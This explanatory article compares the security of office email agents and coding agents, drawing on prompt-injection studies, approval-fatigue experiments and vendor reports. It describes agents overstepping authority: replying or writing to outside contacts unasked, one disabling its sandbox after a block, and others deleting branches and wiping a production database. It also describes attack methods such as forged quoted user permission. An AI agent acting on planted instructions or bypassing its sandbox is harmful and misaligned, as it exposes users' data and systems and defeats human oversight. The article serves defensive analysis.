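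The researchers then gave the emails to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model that could send mail. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary version still sent replies to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, replied more often, to 88.2% and 85.1%. Neither version sent anything in response to older attack emails from LLMail-Inject. Training against familiar attacks had not stopped SecAlign from doing more than the user asked.

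The false claim raised the reply rate by only three or four percentage points. Most of the unwanted replies would have happened without it, because the models ignored what the user had asked for. This kind of error is easier to prevent than deception. A program could remove the send tool whenever the task is to summarise, and CaMeL's planner would not need to include a step that sends mail.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write attacks on an email assistant that ran on the same model. The attacking model knew the assistant's system prompt and could revise its email after each failure, in three separate series of up to 15 attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often, it quoted an invented earlier message from the user in the thread, and the assistant treated the quotation as the user's permission. The best of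 these emails also worked, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The attacker had advantages that a stranger would lack, and the assistant's instructions told it to act without asking. Here too, the user had authorised no replies, so removing the send tool would have stopped every attack. The 96.7% figure measures how badly the model judged what it was allowed to do, and a complete product could do much better.

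In another experiment, agents overstepped their authority without being lied to. A colleague's email contained one request that the agent's user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one that the user hadn't, to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Clear instructions can evidently help a lot, but people who delegate their inbox rarely list everything the agent mustn't do.

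### When the email doesn't contain the answer

Suppose an agent receives an email that appears to come from Dale Clinics, saying Tom agreed by phone to send its invoices to a new address. Tom may have agreed, or an attacker may have invented the call. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it must act on the email with the same probability, p. It then obeys the attacker with probability p and refuses the genuine customer with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that acts on nine in ten such emails refuses only one in ten genuine customers, but it also obeys nine in ten attackers.

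This is the core of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof. A more capable model can't work out the missing fact, because it isn't in the text. A human assistant couldn't either, but would probably ask Tom.

That possibility makes "always" too strong. The proof covers only cases that the agent can't tell apart, and the paper's appendix says it "does not prove that such a pair exists in every deployment". Checking the claim can let an agent tell them apart. If an email quotes a message from Maria, a program can look in her Sent folder for the original. If a supplier wants payments to go to a new bank account, the company can require a call to a number already on file, whatever the supplier writes about prior approval. The proof also counts both errors equally, although holding an invoice for an hour while Tom confirms the address does far less harm than sending it to a thief.

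Office agents are most clearly harder to secure than coding agents when they work alone on claims that nobody has recorded. Offices produce many such claims because people agree to things on the phone and in corridors. A company could require staff to enter every approval in a system the agent can consult, but staff would have to change how they work and would sometimes forget. Each check also covers only certain claims, so an attacker can try a claim that it doesn't cover.

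Coding agents can check more of what they are told than office agents can, because more of the evidence is in the project. If a bug report says the tax calculation rounds the wrong way, the agent can run the program and see. If the report says the head of engineering has approved a release, the agent can't check this by running the program, and it faces the same difficulty as an office agent.

### What people approve

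When the agent can't check a claim, it can ask the user, but the request may not show what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice details into its report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

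Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email, documents or purchasing, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the approval request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
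| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, almost a quarter of the unsafe actions got through. People in a real office might do worse, because unsafe requests would be much rarer and they would have less reason to expect them.

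Rules set in advance may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve or reject every action allowed these seven 40.3% of the time.

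Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had set no rules, yet both groups reported a similar sense of control. Some of the approvals were probably reasonable. For example, most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user might well have welcomed.

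Programmers don't seem to be much better at reviewing permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, but the decline fits what it had seen in ordinary use.

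In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Reading carefully may not be enough either, since approval requests that didn't explain the effect of a command contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

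These studies used different people and tasks, so they can't show whether office workers or programmers judge requests better. Coding has its smallest advantage in how well people judge requests, and a larger one in what happens after a mistake. A programmer who approves a bad edit may still catch it in testing or restore the old version, but an office worker's approval is often the last check before a message is sent.

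Software can handle some of the approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. OpenAI's Auto-review did less well in a test Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. Planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts with Auto-review on and 19.03% with full access, though OpenAI has since updated it.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but its published results cover only Claude Code. In an earlier test, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. It had usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. Office work may test the classifier where it is weakest, because an agent that reads a user's email will find many statements that the classifier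 could misread in this way.

### Why a coding agent may still be more dangerous

Coding agents can do enormous damage because they run whatever code they write, often on a computer that holds the passwords and keys to a company's servers. They install packages by strangers, some of which are malicious, and read bug reports and web pages that may contain planted instructions. Hijacking a coding agent may give an attacker access to the systems that store every customer's data, whereas hijacking a mail assistant can leak a mailbox.

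In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security reported flaws in the browsers built into five coding assistants, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. An ordinary browser stops web pages from running commands on the computer, stops a local file from reading the user's other files, and alone controls what appears in the address bar. The makers of these assistants had relaxed such rules so that the agent could preview a project or read a page, and in each product one of these protections failed.

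- In **Cursor**, a page showed the programmer a harmless button but hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the programmer approved it with one key. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing in the page told it to. This didn't work every time.
- In **GitHub Copilot**, a page could display GitHub's address above a fake login form.
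- In **Codex**, **VS Code** and **Claude Desktop**, a programmer who opened a booby-trapped project and clicked a link could expose the whole disk, including the keys for logging in to other computers.

Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws in October, but Codex and VS Code still had no fix on the 29th. Anthropic and Microsoft had rejected Forever's reports because the programmer must first tell the assistant to trust the project, though Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever's. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, says an assistant is unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

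*The Enterprise's Highest-Risk Deployment*, a report by the security vendor Straiker (2026), calls coding agents the highest-risk AI that a company runs. In Straiker's tests, 36% of successful attacks on coding agents ended with the attacker's code running on the programmer's machine, a higher share than for any other type of agent. For office agents, 91% of successful attacks ended in unnoticed data theft. The figures come from more than 1,700 successful attacks.

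Both of Straiker's percentages describe what attackers gain when they succeed, not how often they succeed. About 36% of successful attacks on coding agents reached the machine, and that share could be the same whether 100 or only ten of every 1,000 attacks succeeded. Straiker also says that coding agents fail "loudly" and office agents silently, but in its own example, an attack on the coding agent Cursor set off no alerts on the monitored computers.

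The office agents ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork are built on the technology of coding agents, so an office agent that runs code on a laptop can have a coding agent's flaws as well as its own. Forever's attack on Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop disguised a malicious project as a financial report, which an office worker could easily open.

### Severity and assurance

A company can have better reason to believe that an attack will fail or do little harm on a coding agent than on an office agent, although Straiker may be right that a successful attack on a coding agent is usually more severe. The company can run a coding agent on a disposable machine with invented data, no network and no keys. Its engineers can test each limit, for example by trying to reach the internet from the machine. Even a completely hijacked agent could then do little beyond spoiling a copy of the code. Someone would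 still have to read the code before using it, because an attacker could have hidden something in a change that works as intended.

Maria's agent could not answer her suppliers under a similar arrangement, because it needs her prices, the suppliers' text and a way to reply. Her employer can make an attack less likely and limit what each message may contain, but it must still rely partly on the model, or Maria, to judge requests correctly. The results of the Gray Swan competition also suggest that office agents are harder to secure than coding agents, but they are weak evidence, so the argument depends mainly on these differences between the tasks.

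Many companies don't use the protections that coding allows. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A coding agent running without those checks on a laptop that stores many access keys is more dangerous than an office agent that can only write drafts. Programmers seem to recognise part of the risk. Of those Salerno and colleagues asked, 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but a mail assistant can't work without access to email.

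Some office tasks are easy to secure, and some coding tasks are not:

| Task | What makes it easier or harder to secure |
|---|---|
| **Easier office tasks** | |
| Copy figures from scanned forms into a spreadsheet with no network access | The agent can't send anything, the originals stay unchanged, and a program can check the totals |
| Summarise published market reports | The agent has no private data to leak, though the summary may be wrong |
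| Answer a customer using only that customer's record | A successful attack reveals nothing about anyone else |
| Offer colleagues a choice of meeting times | A program can verify the recipients and supply the wording |
| **Harder coding tasks** | |
| Change the structure of a live database | Mistakes affect real records at once |
| Install an unfamiliar package on a laptop | The package runs with the programmer's own access |
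| Investigate a fault in a running service | The agent may need real customer data |
| Sort bug reports from the public while holding the project's keys | Strangers write the input, and some of their requests are genuine |

Agents doing the harder coding tasks have already caused failures without any attacker. Anthropic reports that its own agents have deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. Straiker cites a case at the company PocketOS, where a Cursor agent wiped a production database and its backup in under nine seconds. Version control could not have restored the data, because it stores code, not customer records.
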